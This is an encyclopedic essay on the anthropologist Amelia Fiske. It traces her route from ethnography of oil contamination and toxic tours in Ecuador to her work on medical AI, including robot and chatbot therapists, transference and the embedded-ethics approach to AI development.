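# Amelia Fiske: from the anthropology of oil pollution to the ethics of medical AI

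## Anthropological training, the study of harm in Ecuador, and the move into bioethics

Amelia Fiske is a cultural anthropologist and a senior research associate at the Institute for History and Ethics of Medicine of the Technical University of Munich (TUM). She writes on the ethics of medical AI, meaning AI systems used for diagnosis, treatment, care or health research, and leads PARTIALJUSTICE, a European Research Council project on justice for people whom AI has harmed. She first studied oil, living as a doctoral student in the Ecuadorian Amazon among people whose houses stood beside wells and waste pits. According to her TUM profile, she has worked in bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, since 2017.

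What took her from oil to AI was, first of all, a job. In 2017 she joined a biomedical ethics group at Kiel University, in northern Germany, whose members were writing about health data and about patients who do their own research. From there medical AI was a short step. But she also brought a question with her. In Ecuador she had asked who gets to say that harm has happened, and with what instruments, and people on the wrong end of an algorithm have reason to ask that too. (The connection is easier to see now than it can have been in 2017.)

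### Bowdoin, Chapel Hill and the oil fields

Fiske studied at Bowdoin College, a liberal arts college in Maine, as an undergraduate. She then took a PhD in cultural anthropology at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, supervised by Margaret Wiener. In *Breaking the Wall of Algorithmic Injustice*, a 2026 interview with Falling Walls, she mentions both institutions and credits her teachers for her choice of profession. She drew on medical anthropology (the study of how societies understand and treat illness), environmental studies and feminist science studies, according to her profile as a visiting scholar at the Rachel Carson Center, an environmental research institute in Munich.

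Her method was ethnography, in which a researcher spends long periods among the people studied and draws on observation, interviews and documents. She did 27 months of fieldwork between 2011 and 2013, living in the oil provinces of Sucumbíos and Orellana in Ecuador's northeastern Amazon. The Rachel Carson Center lists five funders, including the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Wenner-Gren Foundation and the Social Science Research Council. In her account of the $10,748 NSF grant on Grantome, a database of American research grants, Fiske says she spent four months in 2013 closely following guided "toxic tours" of polluted sites and a community project to map threats to drinking water.

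The resulting dissertation, *Crude Assemblages*, is 284 pages long. The anthropology faculty at Chapel Hill gave it the Manning Award for the outstanding dissertation of 2016. Fiske also received the faculty's Honigmann Prize that year, which honors a graduate student's achievements in sociocultural anthropology.

### What Fiske means by harm

Texaco and the Ecuadorian state began producing oil in the region in the 1960s. *The auger* (Fiske 2020) reports that over twenty years the company drilled 339 wells and extracted an estimated 1.5 billion barrels, while crude and waste fluids went into streams and unlined pits. In 1993 a group of lawyers sued on behalf of 30,000 residents in *Aguinda v. Texaco*. The case spent nearly ten years in American courts and moved in 2003 to Ecuador, where a court ruled in 2011 that Chevron, which had bought Texaco, must pay $9.5 billion. In 2014 a federal judge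 in New York ruled that the plaintiffs' American lawyer had obtained that judgment by fraud.

When Fiske arrived, many people were already trying to establish whether oil had done harm, and how much. She studied their efforts. She argues that the tools people use to measure damage from oil, show it to others and fight over it in court partly determine what counts as harm. In the words of the grant report, she treats harm as "a matter under constant construction".

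Fiske's concept is close to two more familiar ones, dose and liability. A toxicologist thinks of harm in terms of dose, meaning how much of a substance reaches a body, and whether that exceeds the level known to cause injury. A lawyer thinks of liability, meaning damage that a court can attribute to a particular defendant. Fiske's concept instead concerns how an injury comes to be recorded in the toxicologist's data or the court file, and what gets left out in the process.

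Fiske gives an example involving dose in *Attending to the Senses in Toxic Exposure*, an essay that *Medical Anthropology Quarterly* put online in March 2017. A biologist named Camilo showed her a slide in his office in Quito. One side had a diagram he called "EPA's polluted Guy", after the US Environmental Protection Agency, which showed the routes by which chemicals might reach an average person on a contaminated site. The other side had "Ecuador's polluted kid", a photograph of a small child sitting on an oily road with no shoes or shirt. Camilo meant that the average person in the diagram and the child are not exposed to contamination in the same way.

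Fiske asks the people who build exposure models what their models leave out if they assume that everyone wears shoes, or that laundry wets only the hands and forearms. People in the Amazon wash clothes standing in the river, and some families keep drinking from wells that smell of oil because they have nothing better.

A toxicologist could fairly reply that these are faults in the inputs, and that the model would give a better estimate if it accounted for people going barefoot and washing clothes in the river. That seems right as far as it goes, and nothing in the essay suggests that Fiske would reject the better estimate. But she also asks why these people and not others ended up next to the waste, which the model doesn't cover. Settlers came in along with the oil industry and built their homes close to wells and flares, and poverty keeps many of them there. Toxicology usually separates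 that history from how exposure occurs. Fiske wants to keep the two together, so she describes toxicity as something that arises between people and places rather than as a property of chemicals alone.

### The auger on the toxic tour

Her most fully developed example is the auger, a T-shaped metal hand drill that costs between $100 and $200 and brings up a column of soil from a few meters down. Geologists and archaeologists use it routinely. During the Ecuadorian phase of the lawsuit, the judge, lawyers and technical teams travelled to 54 former Texaco sites, where technicians for both sides took soil and water samples. Each side analyzed its own samples, and a panel of court-appointed experts then reviewed both sets of results.

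Donald Moncayo uses the same tool on his tours of the disputed sites. He grew up in the first oil camp that Texaco drilled in Ecuador, just outside the town of Lago Agrio. When the case arrived in 2003, journalists and students began asking to see the sites, and he showed them around. One of the journalists suggested the name "Toxic Tour". American activists had been giving outsiders similar tours of polluted neighborhoods since the environmental justice movement of the 1980s. Fiske went on dozens of Moncayo's tours between 2011 and 2013.

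On one tour that Fiske describes, Moncayo leads a group of photographers to a family's house beside a well platform. A few meters away, a rectangular dip in the ground, overgrown with grass, marks an old waste pit that somebody covered over. He and his assistants dig with an auger and lay out the cores, each about a foot long, in order on a plastic sheet. The soil goes from gray to red to deep brown. Then the auger makes a sucking noise as it leaves the hole, and the next core comes out soaked in crude. People take pictures, somebody leans in to smell it, and others handle it with gloves on.

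In the lawsuit, a core like this became a laboratory figure for the other side to contest, but on the tour the core itself persuades people on the spot. Fiske is clear that the tour does not produce evidence a court could use. In her account, visitors leave convinced of an injustice. They also understand how obvious the contamination is to anyone who lives there, which competing expert reports had obscured over years of litigation.

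An oily soil core from such a demonstration proves that there is oil in the ground. It can't show who left the oil, because the state company worked the same concession as Texaco, or whether the oil caused a given illness. Fiske and Fischer (2023), in *Translating and transforming toxicity*, note that the tours combine what visitors can touch with personal stories of miscarriages or of animals lost in open pits. Emergildo, a member of the indigenous Cofán nationality who often helps lead the tours, tells visitors that his first child died a week after birth because his wife had drunk contaminated water while pregnant. Fiske rightly reports this as his explanation. The soil core makes his story more persuasive but does not test it. The guides were also not neutral, since Selva Viva, the organization behind the tours, had ties to the lawsuit, and Moncayo chose the stops.

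Fiske also worked on a water-mapping project with Clearwater, a grassroots organization that installs rainwater systems in communities where oil has contaminated the water. By 2013, Clearwater had started to train residents to monitor water quality and to build an online map of environmental threats. Fiske watched installations, joined inspections of existing water sources and helped at meetings between the organization and the communities. She then stayed on to help develop a monitoring system for the region. In this work, she was helping to build one of the instruments that, according to her theory, shape what counts as harm. She presents the map as an example of this in her grant report, but she does not say there what it left off or whether anyone's situation changed because of it, so it is much weaker evidence for the theory than the auger.

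### Does oil not poison people anyway?

An obvious objection to describing harm as "made" is that oil poisons people, such as a child who bathes in a polluted river, whether or not anyone measures it. The description could also suit a company that wants to present the harm as a matter of perspective.

Fiske treats the poisoning as real. She writes in her grant report that oil extraction always poses a risk to life, even with the best technology. In *The auger* she writes that residents who lived through the first decades of oil needed no court or laboratory to know that toxic substances were everywhere. For many of them "the 'proof' of contamination was never in question". On her account, instruments turn contamination into harm that other people will recognize and act on. The theory applies equally to a company that insists on chemical thresholds, since these are also an instrument. The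 publisher's description of *Toxic*, her graphic book on the tours, makes the resulting political complaint that the people who carry most of the burden have to keep proving that harm occurred.

This is a good answer if "harm" means recognized harm, but Fiske sometimes goes further. According to the publisher's summary of *Reckoning with Harm* (Fiske 2023), she theorizes that harm is itself a relationship. It is harder to see how this view accounts for an injury nobody has noticed. If a family's well water contained a harmful chemical at a level too low to smell, the family would be harmed in the ordinary sense of the word, but only a laboratory test, not a toxic tour, would detect the chemical. Her fieldwork strongly supports the more modest claim that measuring practices determine which injuries count in public, but it gives much less support to the claim that harm is itself a relationship.

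### The two books

*Reckoning with Harm* (University of Texas Press, October 2023) is the full ethnography. It covers fifty years of settlement and oil, with chapters on evidence, toxic exposure and the tours. In it, Fiske argues against the position of the state and the oil companies that harm is under control and mainly a chemical matter.

The second book began while Fiske was writing up her doctorate and looking for a way to convey what residents had told her, such as that smoke from the gas flares was "thick like marmalade". She recalls in *Engaged Anthropology Grant*, a report for the Wenner-Gren Foundation, that she met Jonas Fischer, a graphic design student, in 2018. They made a short graphic essay, published in English as *Toxic Inheritance*, and took it back to Ecuador in February 2020. They showed it in Quito and then in Lago Agrio, where people she knew from her fieldwork compared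 it with their memories of claiming land in the 1970s or walking to school along the pipelines. The book, *Toxic: A Tour of the Ecuadorian Amazon*, came out in 2024. It sends three fictional visitors on a toxic tour, according to the Rachel Carson Center's announcement. Fiske has since also used graphic storytelling in her work on AI.

In 2025, *Reckoning with Harm* received the Margaret Mead Award of the Society for Applied Anthropology and the American Anthropological Association, and *Toxic* won the Association of American Publishers' PROSE Award for best nonfiction graphic novel.

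### From Kiel to Munich

At Kiel, Fiske was a postdoctoral fellow in the Division of Biomedical Ethics. Her Royal Anthropological Institute entry from those years still lists oil and toxicity as her research topics, but her new topic was citizen science in medicine, in which people who are not professional researchers contribute data or labor to biomedical studies or run their own.

Alena Buyx, a physician with further degrees in philosophy and sociology, headed the division. She had been professor of biomedical ethics at Kiel since 2014 and a member of the German Ethics Council since 2016, and she chaired the council from 2020 to 2024. The third member of the partnership was Barbara Prainsack, a political scientist who moved from King's College London to a chair in Vienna in 2017. According to the University of Vienna, Prainsack has since 2022 chaired the European Group on Ethics, which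 advises the European Commission on science and new technologies. Buyx and Prainsack had been writing together for years, mainly about solidarity in medicine.

In 2018 Buyx left Kiel for TUM, where she became professor of ethics of medicine and health technologies and director of the institute. The year comes from her CV at the German Ethics Council, and the month, September, from a copy of her Wikipedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Fiske's move is harder to date, but she had probably arrived by July 2019, when she listed TUM as her affiliation in a paper. She most likely moved because the head of her group had gone there. TUM's profile of Fiske gives 2017 as the year she entered bioethics, not the year she joined the university. She also spent time in Munich in 2017–18, but as a visiting scholar at the Rachel Carson Center, which belongs to the city's other large university.

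Fiske's work on citizen science fairly clearly reflects her anthropological work in Ecuador. In *Meeting the needs of underserved populations*, Fiske, Prainsack and Buyx (2019) argue that the benefits of citizen science in medical research do not reach everyone equally, although its supporters say it makes such research more democratic. People without money, people far from health services and members of minorities tend to miss out, and some projects create new patterns of exclusion. The paper is an ethical argument with no new data, and it proposes considerations for researchers and funders who want to address these problems.

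### Two early papers on digital health

*Data Work*, published in July 2019 and also by Fiske, Prainsack and Buyx, describes labor that enthusiasts for big data in medicine tend to forget. Fitness trackers and home genetic tests produce a great deal of information, and somebody has to turn it into something a patient can use. The three authors call this data work, and they include both its emotional and technical sides.

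They sort it into three kinds and open each with a short invented scene. The first is the work of deciding what, if anything, to record about oneself. A man wants a health app, finds that its terms of service sign his data over to the company, and cannot tell whether that matters. The second is the work of interpretation. A woman who is thinking of having a child learns that her brother may carry a genetic condition. She reads in a company's leaflet that the test's accuracy varies with ethnicity, and does not know whom to ask what that means for her. The third is the work of bringing a patient's interests and the hospital's into the same conversation. An elderly man entering hospital is asked to agree to a computer-generated frailty score without knowing where the score will go.

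Most of it, the authors argue, falls on patients, families and doctors who have neither the time nor the training. In their survey in Schleswig-Holstein, the state around Kiel, health professionals complained of spending more and more of their appointments explaining why an online genetic test was irrelevant. One remedy they favor is a new profession of health information counselors, who would know statistics, data law and how to talk to patients. They concede that no single measure would be enough.

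The paper warns that people who do not use digital tools become "missing bodies" because their needs drop out of the data on which others base medical decisions, much as the barefoot child dropped out of the exposure model in the Ecuador research. It also argues that algorithms are not neutral and can make inequality worse. It predicts, without testing the claim, that deep learning will help interpret health data but never take over the task entirely. The paper contributes a vocabulary, but because its scenes are invented, it cannot show how much data work people really do.

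The second study, *The double-edged sword of digital self-care* (Fiske, Buyx and Prainsack, 2020), is based on interviews in 2018 with 15 doctors in northern Germany about patients who track their own bodies, test themselves and look up their own diagnoses. *Value-creation in the health data domain* (Fiske, Degelsegger-Márquez and colleagues, 2022), which reuses the interviews, describes the method in more detail. The ethics committee at Kiel approved the study in October 2017. Six women and nine men took part, from specialties including geriatrics, dermatology and emergency medicine. Each interview lasted between 30 and 90 minutes. It began with open questions about self-care and went on to two hypothetical cases, one about a diagnostic test sold directly to consumers and one about a self-tracking device.

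The doctors' accounts of their own practices did not fit well with the "e-patient" then prominent in public debate, who arrives at the surgery with data in hand and takes charge. The authors conclude that patients and clinics take up digital self-care unevenly, and that using it safely and usefully still depends on personal relationships, above all between doctor and patient.

Fifteen interviews cannot show how common any of this was. The researchers found most participants through other participants' recommendations and interviewed native German speakers in English. But all the doctors worked in areas connected with digitization and self-care, so if even they found the e-patient a poor fit, other doctors were perhaps no more likely to recognize the type. The researchers interviewed no patients, so the study's emphasis on the relationship with the doctor rests entirely on doctors' accounts.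 By the time the study appeared, Fiske, Buyx and the physician Peter Henningsen had already examined what happens when a machine takes the clinician's place in that relationship, in their 2019 paper on robot therapists.

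## Robot and chatbot therapists: the work with Peter Henningsen and Alena Buyx

In May 2019, in *Your Robot Therapist Will See You Now*, Fiske, Henningsen and Buyx asked what medicine should do about machines that had begun to take on the work of psychotherapists. They were broadly in favor of the machines, which they thought were promising above all for people who currently get no care, but they attached many conditions.

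Peter Henningsen was the clinician of the three. He trained as a neurologist, then moved to psychosomatic medicine, which treats bodily complaints together with their psychological side. According to his TUM profile, *Prof. Dr. Peter Henningsen*, he studies symptoms such as pain and exhaustion that have no adequate organic explanation, and he was dean of the medical school from 2010 to 2019. TUM's notice of his appointment, *Peter Henningsen* (2005), records that he had also gone through a training analysis, in which a therapist undergoes psychoanalysis as a patient.

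The paper has no statement of who wrote what, but some guesses are possible. The medical ethics framework may be Buyx's, since that is her field. The warning that AI encourages a narrow view of illness, cut off from its social and psychological causes, may come from Henningsen, a psychosomatic physician. The passage on how dealing with objects changes people may be Fiske's, since it is close to what she had written about soil drills in Ecuador.

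Fiske, Henningsen and Buyx collected no new data. They searched the literature by theme and judged the findings by established principles of medical ethics, which include doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' choices and treating people justly. Their method section is one short paragraph with no search terms and no count of papers, so a reader cannot tell what they missed. TUM's press release, *Robot therapists need rules* (2019), calls the result the "first systematic survey" of the field, which overstates how systematic the search was.

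### What counts as embodied AI

An application counts as embodied AI, in the paper's sense, if an algorithm responds to the patient through a body, without expert human guidance. The body can be a robot or just a face icon on a screen. This definition excludes telemedicine, where a human therapist treats the patient remotely, and AI that reads scans or supports a diagnosis, which does not interact with patients.

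The requirement of a body excludes very little. The authors include Woebot, Wysa, Tess and Sara, chatbots that exchanged text messages with their users, because they have "interactive screen presences", and almost every chatbot has one of those. These systems are distinguished mainly by their independence from human guidance, but one of the paper's examples may not have it. In avatar therapy, a patient who hears voices talks to a computer-generated face that stands for the voice. The authors describe the face as run by intelligent algorithms, but in the 2018 London trial they cite, a therapist spoke the avatar's lines, which is closer to the telemedicine they exclude.

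Today's general-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. ChatGPT responds without expert guidance and, like Woebot, has no body. But Fiske, Henningsen and Buyx were defining virtual and robotic *therapists*, and ChatGPT was not built to be one, though people can use it that way. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned adults to a purpose-built therapy app, ChatGPT or no treatment for three weeks, and analyzed 147 of them. Depression scores on one standard questionnaire fell more in both chatbot groups than in the untreated group, by similar amounts (effect sizes of 0.47 for the app and 0.44 for ChatGPT). Neither chatbot had a significant effect on a second depression scale, anxiety or well-being, and the app did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

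This small pilot among people who were not in psychiatric treatment cannot establish that the two are equally good, but it gives no reason to treat them as different kinds of thing. The definition is most sensibly read as covering a general-purpose chatbot whenever somebody uses it for therapy. That makes regulation awkward, because there is no therapy product to approve.

The technology in the paper is now dated. Besides text chatbots, the authors discuss Paro, a furry robot seal for people with dementia, Kaspar and Nao, robots for autistic children, and Roxxxy, a sex robot. None was in widespread clinical use. Buyx told TUM that the algorithms had learned from enormous data sets and could produce "genuine therapeutic statements". Her description fits the systems of 2026 better than those of 2019. *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment* (2026)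 reports that early therapeutic chatbots such as Woebot delivered scripted content by fixed rules, whereas generative systems compose open-ended replies.

### Expected benefits and hard cases

Fiske and colleagues rate reach as the greatest benefit of chatbots. A chatbot could serve people in remote areas, people whose insurance doesn't cover therapy, and people who stay away because of stigma. Some patients may prefer a machine. In one study they cite, patients leaving hospital overwhelmingly preferred a virtual agent to a human because they could set the pace of the information. Patients may also find it less embarrassing to tell a machine that they haven't followed a treatment plan. If chatbots took on some milder cases of depression, clinicians would have more time for the severe ones.

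A therapist who learns that a patient may harm himself or somebody else has a duty to alert others. In the paper's hardest case, the authors ask what should happen if a bot detects from someone's speech a higher risk of self-harm, but the area has no service to refer that person to. They leave the question open. It deserves an answer, because the people they most want chatbots to reach live where services are scarce. They also recommend that apps outside the health system demonstrate reliable referral to appropriate services. Applied strictly, this rule would keep chatbots out of the places that are supposed to gain most from them, though a telephone crisis line might satisfy it in countries that have one.

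Consent raises more ordinary problems. A patient might assume a doctor is reading her messages to a chatbot, and an elderly person might not understand what a monitoring robot does in the house. The authors also cite research in which people complied more readily with a robot's request than with a person's. That could help a patient change a stubborn habit, but it would also make a lonely patient easier to manipulate.

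They worry, too, that patients will carry over onto a robot feelings that belong to other relationships, which psychotherapists call transference, with no person there to receive them. They note that algorithms can reproduce racist or sexist bias. (Malfunction gets a mention as well. In interviews by other researchers, one woman had been stuck in an elevator with a robot, and a robot had run another over.)

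Their concern about human relationships is one of the better parts of the paper, because it leads to something researchers can test. An autistic child who practices taking turns with a robot may get better only at dealing with robots, so a study should measure how the child behaves with people afterwards. The authors apply the same test to sex robots as a treatment for paraphilias such as pedophilia, where the important outcome is the patient's behavior toward other humans. They also report the objection that such robots could legitimize treating women and children as objects.

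### An addition to human care, not a replacement

Fiske told TUM that nobody should treat AI as a "cheaper substitute" for care from a human doctor. The argument for this is scattered through the paper. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. In well-resourced health systems, trained professionals provide a range of care that AI cannot at present match.
2. AI promises savings, so those who pay for mental health care may use it as an excuse to cut human services.
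3. Such cuts would leave some patients with AI alone and could make existing health inequalities worse, which is unjust.
4. Where people have little or no care, AI is better than nothing.
5. Therefore health services should add AI to human care, and somebody should check whether it is displacing any.

The obvious objection is that AI may become as good as a therapist, at least for some conditions. Fiske, Henningsen and Buyx write only that AI is no substitute "at this point". If a chatbot treated mild depression as well as a person could, replacing the person would not be obviously unjust, and insisting on a human might just keep people on a waiting list. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the machines perform, and it needs checking again as they improve. But the worry about cuts would remain even if chatbots improved a good deal, because a health ministry looking for savings could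 replace therapists with a chatbot that it merely presented as equally good.

Another objection is that for many people AI is the only care available. Fiske and colleagues grant this, but with varying confidence. They call AI "decidedly better" than no services, and a little later they call some service "arguably better than nothing", citing no evidence either time. A bot that answers a suicidal person badly could be worse than nothing. Over time, a government with a chatbot in place may also feel less pressure to train therapists. Calling AI "additional" gives little guidance for a district that has no existing services.

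### The seven recommendations

The authors call their analysis preliminary and end with seven recommendations:

1. There should be clear guidance on which applications need standard health technology assessment and regulatory approval, with provisions for AI that people use without professional supervision.
2. Professional associations should issue guidelines on the best use of AI and on training young doctors for it, including in "blended" care, which combines AI with human sessions.
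3. Health services should treat AI as an additional resource and not as an excuse for reducing good human care, and its effect on existing services needs assessment.
4. Ideally, trained mental health professionals should supervise embodied AI. Apps and bots outside health care should have to demonstrate reliable ways of assessing risk and referring people to services.
5. Use should be transparent, with guidance on consent, vulnerability, manipulation, coercion and privacy.
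6. Algorithms need scrutiny for bias and should be open to public debate, and health professionals should learn to explain them to patients.
7. Research should follow the effects on therapy, on other human relationships and on people's sense of themselves, including in the long term.

Most of these are requests for other people to write rules or do studies. The ones about supervision and not cutting human care are specific enough that someone could violate them. The same three authors repeated the call for randomized trials in a book chapter the next year, *The Implications of Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Mental Healthcare for Digital Wellbeing*.

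### Transference and the curious view

The 2019 paper discussed transference in one paragraph. In 2021, Michael Holohan and Fiske published a full paper on it, *Like I'm Talking to a Real Person*. Holohan, a colleague at the Munich institute, had the idea and wrote most of the paper, while Fiske helped develop the argument and wrote parts.

The concept goes back to Freud. In the paper's example, a patient gets on badly with her father, and her therapist's haircut or tone of voice resembles his. She starts to treat the therapist as she treated her father, finds him hard to trust and misses sessions. A therapist who notices this can talk it through with her, and in many schools of therapy this is a large part of treatment.

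In 2019 the question was whether a robot could ever cope with such feelings. Holohan and Fiske also ask whether designers could plan for them. They imagine a patient who is relieved that a chatbot cannot judge him. His mother judges him constantly, and he still sees her as an authority. Because he unconsciously connects authority with judgment, he stops taking the chatbot seriously for the same reason he felt safe with it, and he may give it up. Could a chatbot detect that his attitude had changed, and that the reason lay in his past?

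Holohan and Fiske draw on the theory of Karen Barad, a science studies scholar who builds on the physicist Niels Bohr. Bohr held that using an instrument with fixed parts makes a particle's position meaningful but its momentum meaningless for that measurement. Barad generalizes this, claiming that what people observe is inseparable from the apparatus they use to observe it. Holohan and Fiske treat therapy as an apparatus made up of a therapist, a patient, a room and a weekly hour. A chatbot available all night is a different apparatus, and they expect different feelings to arise in it. The idea is easier to accept here than in Fiske's work on oil, because a patient's feelings toward a therapist, unlike oil in a well, don't exist before therapy begins.

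The evidence is slight, as the authors acknowledge. They found no studies of transference with AI and rely on invented scenarios and remarks by participants in two earlier trials. One participant hoped to be "friends forever" with Woebot, and another felt somewhat as if Tess were a real person. These remarks show fondness, but transference would require such feelings, whether fond or disdainful, to come from an earlier relationship, and the quotations give no evidence of that. *Artificial intelligence and psychoanalysis* (2025) raises another difficulty. An analyst works partly from the feelings that a patient stirs up in the analyst, and an AI cannot feel emotions.

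In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy*, published in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Sedlakova and Trachsel (2022) asked whether such AI is a tool or an agent. They concluded that it cannot be an equal partner in conversation, as a human therapist is, and that therapists should restrict it to specific functions. Holohan, Buyx and Fiske (2023) replied in the same journal with a three-page commentary, *Staying Curious With Conversational AI in Psychotherapy*. *Beyond humanism* (2024) restates Holohan's argument in these pieces that transference helps explain why people credit chatbots with understanding, and that it is an alternative to saying that the machine deceives them.

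The two sides differ over whether chatbots should be judged against human therapists. Holohan and Fiske had already argued that nobody can know which concepts will fit these systems before people have designed and tested them. That is a good reason to study chatbots with an open mind, but a weaker reason to give them to patients without restrictions. Researchers can still study them openly if their use is limited to specific functions. Sedlakova has since moved some way towards Holohan and Fiske's position. In the University of Zurich's *AI in psychotherapy* (2025), she suggests thinking of the AI as a fictional character rather than a digital therapist, which no more involves deception than being absorbed in a novel does.

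### Trials and rules since 2025

The randomized trials that Fiske, Henningsen and Buyx asked for have begun to appear. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise* (2025) reports that 106 of them received access while the rest waited. Symptoms had fallen significantly more in the Therabot group after both four and eight weeks. Users spent an average of about six hours with the chatbot and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with a human therapist.

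*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI platform with face-to-face group therapy as well as a waiting list, which is a harder test than a waiting list alone. In the trial, 995 distressed Israeli students received 12 weeks of the AI platform, group therapy or nothing. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the AI group improved by 2.17 points more than the therapy group and 2.15 points more than the students on the waiting list. Group therapy therefore had almost no effect on anxiety in this trial, so the AI's advantage over it does little to challenge the claim that AI cannot match human care. On depression, the AI group improved by about two points more than the waiting list, and on post-traumatic stress the groups did not differ.

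Other results are less encouraging. Wysa, one of the chatbots in the 2019 paper, went to patients in London who were waiting for talking therapy, which is the additional role that Fiske and her coauthors had in mind. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* (2026) reports that depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Only 76 people took part and 30 dropped out, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (2026) pools 11 trials with 2,220 participants and arrives at a small-to-moderate average benefit, with a confidence interval that includes no effect at all. (The reported p-value of .01 is hard to square with that interval.)

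The 2019 position on replacement has held up reasonably well. None of these trials compared a chatbot with individual therapy from a trained professional. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot work, publicly agrees with Fiske. "There is no replacement for in-person care," he says in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), though he adds that there are far too few providers.

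The recommendation on supervision has the best support. Heinz and colleagues report that during the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times for inappropriate replies such as medical advice. The good results therefore apply to a chatbot monitored by clinicians, and people who download an app or open ChatGPT on their own have no such monitoring.

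In August 2025 Illinois banned therapy by AI and limited licensed therapists to using it for administrative and supporting tasks. The ban is stricter than anything Fiske and her coauthors proposed in their 2019 paper, which called for supervision "ideally" and aimed to reach people without therapists. The American Psychological Association warned in a November 2025 health advisory against using chatbots in place of a qualified professional. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (2026) gives clinicians a way to ask patients who already talk to AI why they use it, how attached they are to it and how it affects their daily functioning. Mental Health Europe's *Study on AI in mental health care* (2025) was still making recommendations on regulation six years after Fiske and her coauthors had made theirs.

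*Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review of 137 studies, 99.3% of which tested closed models and did not give enough information to identify the version. This lack of openness makes public debate about the algorithms difficult.

Researchers have started to measure the relationship between users and chatbots, though mostly as a "working alliance", meaning a sense of a bond and shared goals. Shoshani and colleagues found that students who felt a stronger alliance with the AI also improved more, but people may also warm to a chatbot because they feel better. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed users of a chatbot called Clare in everyday life, which is closer to what Holohan and Fiske had wanted. The 527 people who signed up reported an alliance early on. An alliance score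 does not measure whom the chatbot reminds users of, or whether they find it easier to talk to other people.

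## Ethicists inside AI development teams: the work with Stuart McLennan

In July 2020, Fiske and seven colleagues proposed that ethicists should join medical AI development teams at the planning stage and stay until the system reaches patients, an approach they called embedded ethics. Researchers in Munich have since tried it in seven projects and found some problems that the engineers had missed, but it is still unclear whether the method produces better medical AI.

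Stuart McLennan led the work. He belongs to the same Munich institute as Fiske and has also been affiliated with the University of Basel. *An embedded ethics approach for AI development* (2020), a three-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, set out the idea. *Embedded ethics* (2022), in *BMC Medical Ethics*, gave a fuller version with practical guidance. McLennan is first author of both, Fiske second and Buyx last. Sami Haddadin, a roboticist who directed TUM's robotics school, and Ruth Müller, a professor of science and technology policy, also co-wrote both.

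In 2020, Fiske led a commentary with Daniel Tigard and others, *Embedded Ethics Could Help Implement the Pipeline Model Framework for Machine Learning*. It proposes embedded ethicists as a supplement to another group's framework, which sets out ethical questions for each stage of building a medical AI system. The order of names suggests that she contributed substantially to the idea, but it should not be credited to her alone.

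### What embedded ethics is

McLennan and colleagues define embedded ethics as "the ongoing practice of integrating ethics into the entire development process". In practice, an ethicist goes to the development team's meetings and asks what the device is for, who will benefit and who might get hurt. The ethicist and the engineers work on the answers together while the design can still change.

The same name is also used for university courses that bring philosophers into computer science classes. McLennan and colleagues welcome such teaching but doubt that it will be enough, because applying ethical principles well takes long training and few engineers will become experts in both fields. They also doubt that lists of principles are much help. A review they cite found 84 documents of principles or guidelines for AI, which were converging on ideas familiar from medical ethics, such as justice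 and avoiding harm. An engineer can't work out from the principle of justice alone which patients' data to collect. Ethics committees often see a system only when it reaches clinical trials, after its developers have made most of the important choices.

Embedded ethics differs in subtler ways from Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI), an approach in research policy that asks innovators to anticipate the effects of their work, involve the public and respond to what they hear. McLennan and colleagues concede that their aims closely resemble those of RRI. They point out that one popular definition of RRI mentions marketable products, whereas an embedded ethicist shouldn't assume that a technology is the best solution, but this objection applies only to that definition. The more important difference is that writers on RRI want to improve how institutions govern innovation, while embedded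 ethicists do not try to govern it. Engineers may well speak more freely to an ethicist who cannot stop their project, but that lack of power is also a drawback.

### The 2022 guidance

The guidance has nine points under four headings: aims, integration, practice, and expertise and training. The aims are to anticipate, identify and address ethical issues, and to do so repeatedly with the developers. McLennan and colleagues define an ethical issue as any uncertainty or disagreement about what to do, whether inside the team, in the literature or in society, so the term covers problems as different as biased training data and the loss of jobs in care.

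Integration means regular contact. Ideally the ethicist is a dedicated member of the team, like Jeantine Lunshof at Harvard's Wyss Institute, who for years attended lab meetings, wrote papers with the scientists and helped draft their research protocols. A team that cannot afford this can have an ethicist from elsewhere join its meetings, online if necessary. Calling an ethicist only when the developers notice a problem is not enough, because they may miss problems.

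Under practice, McLennan and colleagues ask ethicists to state which ethical theory they are using and why it suits the project. They say the team should settle at the start who has the final say, which may be the lead developer or the whole team. They also want the ethicist's reasoning published as far as trade secrets allow, and a procedure for disagreements between ethicists and developers. Unfortunately, they don't say what that procedure should be.

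Finally, an embedded ethicist needs skill in ethical analysis and a basic grasp of both the technology and the field of medicine where doctors will use it. Graduates of ethics programs qualify, and so do people from anthropology, sociology or the philosophy of science who have studied ethical issues in medicine or technology. Fiske fits this description well. The job involves sitting in on other people's work for months and asking why they do it that way, which is close to ethnography, and she had already worked in much this way with Clearwater in Ecuador.

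### Care robots in Garmisch-Partenkirchen

In *Embedded Ethics in Practice*, Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2025) describe the seven Munich projects and nine methods the embedded researchers used. Theresa Willem led the paper, and Fiske is eleventh of its fifteen authors. One of the projects accompanied the Geriatronics Lighthouse Initiative, which is developing robots to help older people live independently.

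Buyx gave an early example in a TUM interview, *Professor Alena Buyx on the embedded ethics approach in AI development* (2020). The initiative planned model apartments in which older people would share their living space with robots. An open layout with few doors would let the robots move around easily. The engineers had not explicitly considered that the residents, who were used to private rooms, might find this upsetting until it came up at a joint meeting.

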